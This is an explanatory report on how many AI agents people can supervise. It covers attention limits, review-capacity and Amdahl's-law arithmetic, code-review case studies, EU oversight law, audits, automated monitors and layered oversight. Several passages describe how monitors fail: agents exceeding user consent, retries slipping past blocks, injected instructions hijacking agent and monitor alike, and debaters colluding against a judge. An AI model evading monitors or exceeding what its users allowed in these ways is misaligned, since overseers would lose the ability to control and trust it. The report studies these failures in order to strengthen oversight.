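Planted errors may be worth using when real errors are rare. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to make people set a better threshold for rare targets. Most failed, but short bursts of practice with common targets and immediate feedback worked, and people kept a good threshold when targets became rare again.

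Breaks and feedback help people stay attentive during long watches. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break or even a telephone call reduced or removed the decline, and so did telling people how well they were doing. In another early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30 seconds off every five minutes markedly reduced missed targets. Feedback is harder to give to someone supervising agents, because somebody has to know what the supervisor missed.

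Returning to manual work can also restore attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people watch an automated engine display in a flight simulator while they did other tasks. After about 40 minutes, they caught few of the automation's failures. Some then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes, and this group later caught significantly more failures than people who had only watched. Bainbridge had recommended a short period of manual control in every shift.

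Training has had mixed results against automation bias. In a simulated flight study by Skitka and colleagues (2000), people who had been taught about the bias followed fewer wrong recommendations from the computer, but were just as likely to miss events it didn't flag. Pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, so a company that asks two supervisors to approve the same agent's work can't assume that it has doubled the protection.

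Display design also matters. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 participants on designs that make people think before they accept a computer's answer, for example by having them decide for themselves first. People using these designs accepted fewer wrong answers than people who only saw an explanation, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. A company that chooses software by user satisfaction might therefore choose the less safe design.

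Cutting the number of requests saves time and may also make each review better. Suppose 20 of the billing agent's 2,000 actions are bad, and its supervisor misses errors at the rates in the luggage experiment. If she reads everything, she catches 14. If a filter shows her only 200 actions, including all 20 bad ones, errors are ten times as common in what she reads, so she catches about 17. The filter could leave out up to three bad actions and she would still catch at least as many as by reading everything.

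These results make it unlikely that poor attention is a fixed limit. But most of them come from simple tasks that lasted minutes or hours, while people supervise agents for months. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends breaks, rotation, planted errors and regular work without AI, and calls for studies of how well such measures work with agents. Most of these measures take up supervisors' time. A company that followed Mackworth and gave its supervisors half an hour off after every half-hour of watching would need two people for one continuous watch.

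## When supervision becomes the limit on deployment

A company may run out of hours in which people can check agents' work before it runs out of agents. Supervision is then its binding constraint, meaning that slightly more checking time would allow more output, while the other limits still have slack.

### The review-capacity model

Suppose the software company has ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day checking agents' work, or 60 hours in total. Each agent produces eight changes a day, and a proper review of one change takes half an hour. The company can keep up only if

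agents × changes per agent × share reviewed × hours per review ≤ reviewers' hours.

Suppose each agent makes eight changes a day, each change takes half an hour to review, and the human reviewers have a combined 60 hours a day. If they review every change, each agent needs four hours of review a day, so they can support 15 agents. If each agent doubles its output to 16 changes, it needs eight hours of review, and the same people can support only seven agents. If they review just one change in ten, they can support 150 agents at the original output.

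With full review, the company can complete at most 120 changes a day however fast its agents are, because each review takes half an hour and its reviewers have 60 hours a day in total. Faster agents only reduce the number of agents it needs. More accurate agents raise output, because reviewers reject fewer changes. If reviewers reject a quarter of the changes, 120 reviews yield 90 accepted changes, compared with 108 if they reject a tenth.

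Review limits deployment only when it is tighter than the other limits. Suppose the company has enough computing power for 40 agents, and its customers want 200 changes a day, which would take 25 agents. If the company can review the work of only 15 agents, review is the limit. Each extra hour of review then adds two changes a day, until the company has 100 hours, which is enough for all 200. Hours beyond that add nothing, because customers don't want more changes.

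The company can therefore solve the problem by hiring more reviewers, if they are available. If a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, each review costs $50, so hiring makes sense when a change is worth more than the combined cost of producing and reviewing it. But new reviewers need time to learn the system. The existing team may also be unable to do sixty hours of review well. If reviewers' performance suffers once they are busy more than 70% of the time, as it did in the supervisory-control studies discussed earlier, the company should count on 42 hours, which is enough for only ten agents.

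### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described a similar limit in 1967. If a share *p* of a job can go *N* times faster and the rest cannot, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*).

Suppose a database migration takes 100 hours by hand, and people must still do 20 hours of the work when agents do the rest. Agents that work ten times as fast as people cut the other 80 hours to eight, so the job takes 28 hours, a speed-up of 3.6. Agents that work 100 times as fast bring the total down to 20.8 hours, a speed-up of 4.8. Even infinitely fast agents would leave 20 hours of human work, so the speed-up can never exceed five.

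The human part of the work can change, however. If developers need longer to check code they didn't write, the 20 hours might become 30, and the cap would fall to 3.3. If better tools cut the 20 hours to 10, the cap would rise to 10. Once agents are very fast, reducing the human part helps much more than making the agents faster.

The company could start other migrations while one waits for review. This would keep its agents busy but wouldn't avoid the cap. At 20 human hours per migration, 60 hours a day cover three migrations, five times the 0.6 that the same people could complete by hand.

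Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the productivity gain. Anthropic writes that "human code review has become a new bottleneck", which it links to Amdahl's law.

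That statement doesn't include figures for reviewers' hours or waiting times, so it doesn't show how much the bottleneck reduces output. Merged code still increased eightfold, so review can't have held output near its old level. This may be partly because an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. People or other checks would have had to find the rest.

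### The novelty bottleneck

Amdahl's law takes the human share of the work as given. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers an explanation of where it comes from. In Liang's model, a task consists of *E* decisions. A fraction *n* of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. People have to specify those decisions, verify the output, correct errors and divide the task into pieces that the agent can handle. If the last three cost *v*, *c* and *d* per decision, total human effort is

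*H* = (*n* + *v* + *c* + *d*) × *E*.

Better agents reduce the coefficient in brackets, but a task twice as large still takes twice the human effort. Human effort stops growing with the task only if all four terms fall to zero, so the model has no intermediate stage in which, for example, a task four times as large takes only twice the effort.

Liang illustrates this with simulations in which specifying one decision takes one unit of human effort. When 30% of decisions were novel, an ordinary agent required 0.84 units per decision, while a more accurate agent that caught most of its own mistakes required 0.36. Specifying what the person wanted accounted for 0.30 of that 0.36, because the simulation gave both agents the same share of novel decisions. For both agents, effort grew almost exactly in proportion to the size of the task. The simulations show what the assumptions imply but, as Liang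 acknowledges, do not prove them.

| Assumption | What would weaken it |
|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent | One general instruction settles many later decisions |
| A fixed share of decisions is novel | The agent is partly right about what the person wants |
| People must inspect a share of the output | Tests or proofs can check the work automatically |
| People know what they want, and the agent has no goals of its own | People work out what they want along the way, or the agent pursues its own goals |
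| The agent does not learn during the task | Each answer makes later questions less likely |

Some assumptions could fail without reducing human effort. People who discover what they want only by reacting to an agent's work have to stay more involved. Automatic checks also don't help with specification, since a test can show that an agent's answer is wrong without showing what the person wanted.

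The assumption that a fixed share of decisions is novel seems weakest for repetitive work. Migrating 10,000 customers involves ten times as many records as migrating 1,000, but probably far fewer than ten times as many new questions. If the nth decision had a 1/n chance of being novel, the first 1,000 decisions would include about 7.5 novel ones and the first 10,000 only about 9.8. Liang considers this kind of learning the most likely reason the model would fail, but argues that current agents do not learn this way during a task.

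The coefficient can also matter more than the emphasis on scaling suggests. Suppose each of the billing agent's actions has a 99% chance of succeeding, and its supervisor wants at least an 80% chance that everything since her last check is correct. By Liang's formula, she must check every 22 actions, or about 91 times in a 2,000-action migration. At 99.9% reliability, she must check only every 223 actions, or about nine times.

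The formula implies that each additional nine of reliability makes these checks about ten times rarer, a more hopeful result than Liang's claim that their frequency falls only logarithmically as agents improve. If the company then gives its agents tasks ten times as long, the supervisor still makes about 90 checks per task. Human effort is proportional to task length at any fixed level of reliability, but it need not grow over time if reliability improves as fast as tasks lengthen.

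Testing the model would require a measure of novelty that doesn't depend on the result. Liang cites a 2025 METR trial as consistent with the model. In that trial, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, which Liang attributes to the tasks being highly novel to the AI. That is plausible, but without a separate measure of novelty, one could use the model to explain a speed-up equally well by calling the tasks routine.

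Liang also considers adding more people, who can divide the work but have to coordinate. Faster agents give each person more output to reconcile with everyone else's. With illustrative numbers, agents that raise each person's throughput tenfold reduce the best team size for a large project from 100 people to 18, and the completion time from 100 units to 55. Hiring reviewers may therefore help less than the review-capacity model implies, because that model leaves out the work of coordinating.

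### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

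Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI use probably accounts for only part of this increase. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same months gives an estimate that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. It should have fallen sharply if review had simply blocked the extra work. The way the company reviewed its code changed more.

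| Share of pull requests that received | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests than before, but a larger number. For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it later had about 310. People reviewed 89 of the original 100 and about 211 of the 310. Reviews with comments rose from 39 to about 65, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. Pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

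The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that each person's capacity for careful review hardly grew, but that the company did not let it limit output. In the review-capacity model, this corresponds to reviewing a smaller share of changes and spending less time on each review, rather than limiting the number of changes.

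The company also saw no obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. Automated review may have replaced much of the human checking, or some of that checking may have been unnecessary.

However, developers can undo a bad change only after someone notices it is bad. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss some defects, service incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that a growing number of pull requests can make the share of reversals look lower. The results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker against a gradual decline.

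### Review in other projects

Human review has also become sparser in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor rose by 183%. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell to 36% of their initial rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

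Very roughly, these figures imply that total comments stayed level or rose a little while the amount of code nearly tripled. The share of non-AI pull requests that received a human review stayed at about 80%, so an organisation tracking only this share would have missed the change. For accounts that submitted at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, often with automation tools, the share fell from about 50% to under 30%.

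Fewer comments don't necessarily mean less attention. The code may have had fewer problems, or automated reviewers may have dealt with the trivial ones. The researchers also detected AI use in only 17% of pull requests by the end. They consider this a minimum, so many changes in the non-AI group probably involved AI too.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, but those from four of the five agents received more comments. This is compatible with the finding of Bodkin and colleagues, who counted comments per line rather than per pull request. A 600-line change with three comments has more comments than a 100-line change with one, but half as many per line.

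### When supervision binds

Supervision limits deployment only when several conditions hold together.

1. Errors are costly enough to justify review, or a law, contract or customer requires it.
2. The company can't cheaply automate the checking or rely on a sample.
3. Computing power, demand and money are not scarcer than reviewers' time.
4. Somebody holds work back until a person has reviewed it.

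The first condition depends on how often the agent makes mistakes as well as how much they cost. If a change has a 1% chance of containing a serious error and a reviewer would catch 70% of such errors, a $50 review pays for itself only if the error would cost more than about $7,100. If a better agent lowers that chance to 0.1%, the threshold rises to about $71,000. Better agents can therefore loosen the limit that supervision puts on deployment, because fewer changes are worth reviewing, unless the agents also take on work where mistakes cost more.

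Billing agents could meet the second condition for some changes but not others. A program can confirm that every customer's total matches the old database, but it may not be able to check whether a new discount rule reflects what the sales team promised. Checking only a sample of changes could easily miss one that would delete every record.

The company that doubled its output probably met the third condition. In April 2026 it spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, or about $19 per pull request. Careful human reviews, at an assumed $50 each, would have cost more than the AI. But spending on the AI had risen about twentyfold in nine months. Another such increase would make it about $17,000 per developer each month, and the company might then run short of money before it ran short of reviewers.

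That company did not fully meet the fourth condition, since almost a third of its pull requests went without human review by the end. Meeting this condition depends on policy, so we can't predict whether deployment will slow down from a shortage of reviewers alone.

### Deploying without enough review

Suppose the billing company ignores its limit and runs 50 agents, which produce 400 changes a day. Its reviewers could check 120 of them properly and leave the other 280 unreviewed, or they could approve all 400 after spending nine minutes on each instead of 30. Approving all 400 looks better in the records, because every change has a person's name beside it, but leaving some unreviewed may be safer, because the company knows which changes nobody has checked and can restrict what they can do.

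Competition makes it harder for a company to limit deployment to what people can supervise. A rival that skips review can ship 400 changes a day while a careful company ships 120, and customers may not notice the difference in safety for years.

A company also has too little reason to review if other people bear most of the harm. Suppose a serious error costs its customers $18,000 and the company itself $2,000. If the chance of an error is 1% and a $50 review has a 70% chance of catching it, the review prevents an average of $140 of harm, so it is worthwhile overall. But it saves the company only $14, so a company that considers only its own costs will skip it.

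Developers sometimes hold back, as OpenAI did when it paused work on its models, but those pauses followed incidents and worrying test results, not because developers had calculated that reviewers were out of time. Without an outside requirement, many companies seem likely to accept less thorough review when review becomes a bottleneck, at least for work where mistakes do little harm or are slow to appear.

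### The EU duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act could supply such a requirement. Article 14 says that providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain, the provider must enable the people assigned to this task to do several things, as appropriate and proportionate:

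- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

These duties apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. A system qualifies if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within listed areas such as education or the administration of justice. Many agents, probably including the billing agent, don't qualify. EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

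The Act requires the deployer, the organisation that uses a high-risk system, to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if certain risks arise. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, however, the Act does not clearly require deployers to implement the oversight measures that providers specify. This leaves a gap, because the deployer decides how many agents to run and how many people to hire.

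These provisions do not set a maximum number of agents per person or a minimum time per review, so their effect on deployment will depend largely on how regulators interpret "effectively". If it means that overseers must have enough time to understand what they approve, review capacity becomes a legal limit on deployment. If a trained person with a stop button is enough, a company could comply while running far more agents than that person can follow.

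Gardhouse and colleagues consider Article 14 a poor fit for agents because it assumes that people can understand a system's behaviour in real time and can stop or reverse it. Someone must specify in advance what should trigger an automatic shutdown, which is difficult for an agent in unfamiliar situations. Restoring an earlier state is impossible once the agent has done something irreversible. These objections are strong for an agent that sends payments, but weaker for one that works on a copy of a database and waits for approval.

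They also note that oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the reason for using an agent. This is not necessarily a flaw in the law, because the duty of oversight should discourage uses that are profitable only when nobody checks work that could seriously harm people.

### Legal responsibility and span of control

A manager's span of control is the number of people or activities they can effectively direct. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that the speed and volume of agents' actions exceed the span of control of the person legally responsible for them. This is a problem even with one agent per person, and it becomes acute when one person is responsible for many.

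They argue that people and organisations remain responsible even when supervision no longer covers every action. They cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also argue that companies can't escape liability by saying that agents are unpredictable, because published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions. A responsible director therefore could not authorise an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority.

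This argument supports a duty to take precautions more clearly than it supports a fixed ratio of agents to people. Companies have long been responsible for their employees' actions, even though no manager could inspect them all. Blycha and colleagues note that the law has let one person control a large workforce by delegating authority within defined limits. They propose software that would apply a responsible person's rules before an agent takes each action and refer only unresolved cases to that person. They are promoting their own design, and they list testing it as an open question.

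Liability could still make supervision the limit on deployment, because it makes errors more expensive for the company. In the earlier example, a company that had to compensate its customers for their $18,000 in losses would save an average of $140 by doing a $50 review. But courts usually act after the harm, and the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only if victims can trace the harm to an agent and its owner.

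A current case may clarify how much monitoring the law requires. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Because OpenAI is being sued as a developer of AI models, the outcome may be less relevant to companies that only use agents.

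### Measuring oversight capacity

AI companies increasingly use agents to carry out AI research, so a shortage of oversight there could affect the models that everyone else later uses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for tracking this problem. It defines the oversight gap as the difference between the amount of oversight needed and the amount achieved. Oversight capacity is the ability to achieve oversight, including people's understanding of the research as well as their time and tools.

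Oversight capacity can go unused. A company with ten skilled reviewers may still achieve little oversight if it gives them other work. Automation might free up researchers' time for oversight, but they could use it to make models more capable instead. The proposed metrics therefore cover several quantities.

| Metric | What it could show |
|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people actually do oversight work |
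| How many deliberate sabotage attempts the oversight system catches in tests | How well the system can detect subversion |
| How many defects remain in AI-generated work at each level of oversight | Whether more oversight leads to fewer errors |
| Which actions agents may take without approval | How much oversight the research may need |

No single metric is enough. For example, if researchers spend fewer hours on oversight, they may be neglecting it or may have better tools. A company that also tracked defects could better judge which explanation was right. It could learn more by repeating the sabotage tests at different workloads. If reviewers caught 80% of the attempts when they checked ten changes a day but only 40% when they checked 40, the company would have a direct estimate of where more work starts to weaken oversight.

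Bodkin and colleagues point out that a company cannot tell from metrics like these when to stop. They propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors select a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain its design, execution and results without help from AI. At least one person must be able to answer adequately on each important aspect, although nobody has to explain a model's inner workings better than the field as a whole can.

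If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures would lead to stronger measures, such as suspending the unit's permission to release anything. This would meet the fourth condition for supervision to limit deployment, because a lack of human understanding would hold work back even when the agents could continue.

The audits would also take time. If each one occupies two auditors and three researchers for six hours, including preparation, it uses 30 working hours, enough for 60 half-hour reviews. The company would have to decide whether those reviews would catch more errors than the audits would prevent. The proposal predicts that people will check their work more carefully if they know they may have to explain it. It cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more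 and showed less automation bias.

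## Ways to supervise more agents with the same people

A company that is short of reviewers can prevent more harm with each hour of review. It can check a sample of the work, focus on the riskiest work, have software check first, or arrange supervisors in layers. It can also restrict its agents so that less of their work needs checking.

### Random audits

A random audit needs a complete log of agents' actions, a fraction *f* of them to check, and a reviewer who can recognise a bad one. Software draws the sample and the reviewer reads it. If she finds a bad action, she searches the log for others like it. When the log contains *k* bad actions, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

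1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

| Bad actions in the log | Chance of catching at least one with a 2% audit | Fraction to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 95% |
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 100 | 87% | 3% |

Audits therefore work best on faults that repeat. If a billing agent puts the wrong tax rate on 100 invoices a day, an audit of 2% of its actions will probably catch the fault on the first day, after about 50 wrong invoices on average. If the agent deletes the customer database once, the same audit has a 98% chance of missing it.

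The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad action she reads. If she recognises only 70%, her chance of catching at least one of the 100 wrong invoices falls from 87% to 76%. She may do worse when faults are rare, because of the low-prevalence effect.

A clean audit is also easy to overrate. Suppose she checks 300 random actions and finds no faults. If 1% of all actions were faulty, she would get a clean sample only 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% of the time, so she can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. In a fleet that takes 500,000 actions a day, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 5,000 faulty actions a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 clean checks, or 250 hours of work at thirty seconds each. She would also have to start again whenever the company changed the model or the work.

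One precedent is network security, where teams coped with growing traffic by sampling it, for example by logging one packet of data in every 1,000 (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026, *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*). Sampling at that rate will almost certainly capture part of an attack that sends 5,000 packets but miss an attack that needs only one.

### Choosing what to review next

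A supervisor who knows which actions are risky can do better than reviewing a random sample. She should spend her next minute of review where it prevents the most expected loss. To estimate this for each piece of work, she multiplies the chance of a serious fault by the loss it would cause and by the chance that her review would prevent that loss, then divides by the minutes the review takes.

| Work awaiting review | Chance of a serious fault | Loss | Chance that review prevents it | Minutes | Loss averted per minute |
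|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of refunds | 1% | $50,000 | 80% | 10 | $40 |
| Deletion of archived records | 0.1% | $1,000,000 | 50% | 20 | $25 |
| Email to customers | 20% | $200 | 90% | 2 | $18 |

The supervisor checks the email last, even though it is the most likely to be wrong. The order can also change during a review. If she finds most of the faults in the refunds within five minutes, another five minutes on them may prevent less than $25 of losses a minute, and she should move on to the deletion.

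Agents can use the same reasoning to decide whether to ask for help. Foster describes this as balancing the cost of an interruption against the risk of acting alone. If an interruption costs $10 in lost time, the agent should ask about the refunds whenever the chance of a fault is above 0.025%, and about the email only when it is above 5.6%.

The method fails when the risk estimates are wrong, and the estimates for rare disasters are the hardest to get right. If the true chance of a bad deletion is 1% instead of 0.1%, reviewing the deletion averts $250 of losses a minute and should come first. Even after seeing 300 clean deletions, the supervisor could barely tell the two rates apart. The agent's own estimate may not help, since the agent may be overconfident. If she never reviews the work she considers safe, she won't discover when she is wrong about it. Spending perhaps a tenth of her time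 on random audits would correct some of these errors, though most of that time would go to work that is fine.

Many companies do not yet rank work by risk. Srikumar and Nguyen write that engineering budgets currently determine what companies monitor. They recommend heavier monitoring for an agent that runs compliance checks on loan applications than for one that summarises meeting notes.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

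An automated monitor is software, often an AI model, that scores every action agents take and alerts a person to those that score above a threshold. It needs a record of each action and a description of what the agent is allowed to do. It can check far more actions than people can, but when nearly all of them are harmless, even a low rate of false alarms produces a huge number of alerts.

Say a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 500 actions a day, and one action in 10,000 is a violation. The monitor detects 95% of violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions. Of the 500,000 daily actions, 50 are violations, and the monitor catches about 48 of them. It also raises about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. At three minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take about 250 person-hours a day.

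Two reviewers with six hours each can handle only 240 alerts. With 48 real ones, that leaves room for 192 false alarms, so the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.04%. The company could do this by raising the current monitor's threshold, but in the signal detection model with normally distributed scores, detection would fall from 95% to about 73%. Missed violations would rise from two or three a day to 13 or 14. Only a monitor that separates good actions from bad ones more accurately can avoid this trade-off.

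The same problem already exists in cybersecurity. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. They add that an alert about an AI agent may need more than quick sorting, because the reviewer may have to work out, for example, whether a decision about a bank's client was defensible or discriminatory.

### How well a real monitor performs

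Anthropic built a monitor for Claude Code that decides whether the agent may take an action without asking the user. Reading files and editing files within the project need no check. For riskier actions, the monitor first makes a quick, strict yes-or-no check. If it flags the action, it checks again using step-by-step reasoning.

The second look reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

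A false-alarm rate of 0.4% would still produce 2,000 false alarms a day in the fleet of 1,000 agents. Anthropic saves people's time by sending a blocked action back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way. A person is alerted only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry by the agent instead of taking up three minutes of somebody's attention.

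The weakness of this design is that an agent can keep trying. If each attempt at a forbidden action has an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 43%. Real attempts are probably not independent, and the agent has instructions not to work around the block, so this figure only illustrates how retries can raise the risk.

The alternative to an automated monitor is often a person who clicks "allow". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the agent's ordinary requests. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the monitor blocked 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the monitor's rate did not change.

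This is strong evidence that a monitor can work better than habitual approval. It doesn't show that the monitor works better than careful review, because the testers were working on somebody else's project and had nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic also sells the product, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Results can be much worse when instructions are vague. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test with 128 scenarios based on four routine jobs, such as cancelling a running task or deleting old files. The monitor missed 81% of the actions the testers judged unauthorised and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the AI model, because the product's rules allow them without a check. An AI model did most of the labelling and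 people verified its labels, and the scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the 81% is a poor estimate of everyday performance. The test still shows that the rules that decide which actions to check can fail as badly as the check itself.

OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents produces a manageable number of alerts. IT Brief UK, a trade publication, reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, or roughly seven a day, and many of those were deliberate tests by staff. No conversation triggered the most severe alert. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but it is a fairly easy standard because employees report only what they notice.

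### What monitoring costs

Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* that computing costs may double if the model that powers an agent also reads everything the agent writes. Costs may rise further if the monitor writes out its own reasoning. A smaller model costs less but may miss what a larger one would catch, and competition pushes companies towards the cheaper monitor.

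Checking in stages reduces the cost of monitoring. Suppose a full check of every action would cost as much as running the agent, while a quick check would cost 1% as much and flag 8.5% of actions. Running the full check only on flagged actions then adds 1% + 8.5% = 9.5% to the cost instead of 100%. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this approach in another system, which screens its models' answers for forbidden content, and reduced the added cost from 23% to about 1%.

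A company must pay for log storage as well as computing. Suppliers may hold part of the record and not share it. Logs can also contain private information, so keeping more of them creates a privacy risk.

### When the monitor makes the agent's mistakes

A monitor helps most when it makes different mistakes from the agent. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistakes and a monitor misses 5% of them, or 50. If the monitor also shares the misunderstanding behind 100 of those mistakes and always accepts them, it misses those 100 plus 5% of the other 900, for a total of 145.

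Adding a second copy of the monitor does little about this. Even if its other errors were independent, the two together would still miss the same 100 mistakes and about two more. A different monitor that misses a random 5% of all mistakes would reduce the 145 missed mistakes to about seven. A company therefore gains much more from adding a different kind of check than from repeating the same one.

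Models can have similar blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how much two language models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. A model judging other models' answers gives higher scores to those whose mistakes resemble its own. METR's investigators took a similar risk when they used copies of Sol to analyse agents that included copies of Sol.

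The agent and monitor can also fail together because they read the same text. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a malicious instruction that takes over an agent and then takes over the monitor when it reads the same instruction, so there would be no alert. Anthropic reduces this danger by showing its monitor the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. The agent then can't argue the monitor into approving something. But the monitor has less context, so it can't tell, for example, whether the agent found a file name in a document or made it up.

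People and monitors may also share blind spots. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people blocked six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the monitor missed. They would have blocked about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the monitor's. This suggests that people tended to miss the same commands as the monitor, so adding an inattentive approver to the monitor would have raised the combined detection rate by less than one percentage point.

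### Supervisors in layers

Long before AI, companies coped with limited attention by adding managers. One supervisor can direct ten others, who each direct ten more, who each direct ten agents. In this structure, 111 supervisors oversee 1,000 agents. If all the supervisors except the top one are AI systems, only one person is needed.

Instructions and reports can lose information at every level. If each of three levels passes on 90% of what the person above intended, the agents receive 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the original intent. Likewise, if each level recognises and passes on 90% of serious problems, the person at the top hears of about 73% of them.

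*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) used this kind of compounding loss to explain why firms do not grow without limit. To illustrate, suppose each agent costs $100 a day and produces work worth $150 if it exactly follows the intent at the top, and that this value falls in proportion to the intent lost.

| Levels | Agents | Intent that arrives | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
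| 2 | 100 | 81% | $2,150 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73% | $9,350 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 66% | −$15,850 |

The company should stop at three levels, although a fourth would produce more useful work in total. The table leaves out the cost of the supervisors and counts misdirected work as worthless rather than harmful. Including that cost or any such harm would make the fourth level look worse.

Wider spans reduce the number of levels, but leave each supervisor with less time for each subordinate. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* weighs wages against delays in decisions and concludes that spans should widen towards the bottom. For example, a company could cover the same 1,000 agents with spans of 5, 10 and 20 from top to bottom. If the middle supervisors were cheap software, wages would matter less compared with delay, and the best spans would be more equal.

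In a model by Calvo and colleagues, loss of control across the levels of a hierarchy limits a firm's size only if workers can tell when somebody is monitoring them. This result supports unannounced audits at every level. However, the model concerns workers' effort, and an agent that has misunderstood its task will do the wrong thing whether or not it expects a check.

A user's intent can get lost when one agent hands a task to another. The second agent treats the first one's instruction as if it came from the user, so everything it does appears authorised. Anthropic's monitor therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while it can still be compared with the user's request. It also reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first.

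### Scalable oversight

Layers of AI supervisors eventually raise the problem of how a weaker supervisor can judge a stronger system. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In its experiments, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without it. Imperfect AI help can therefore improve a person's judgement, at least when the person knows not to trust it completely.

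Other methods rely on competition. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge learns things it would otherwise miss. Usually, two systems defend opposite answers. Debate fails if the judge can't follow the dispute or if the debaters cooperate to mislead it. It also doesn't necessarily save people time, since a human judge still has to read the arguments.

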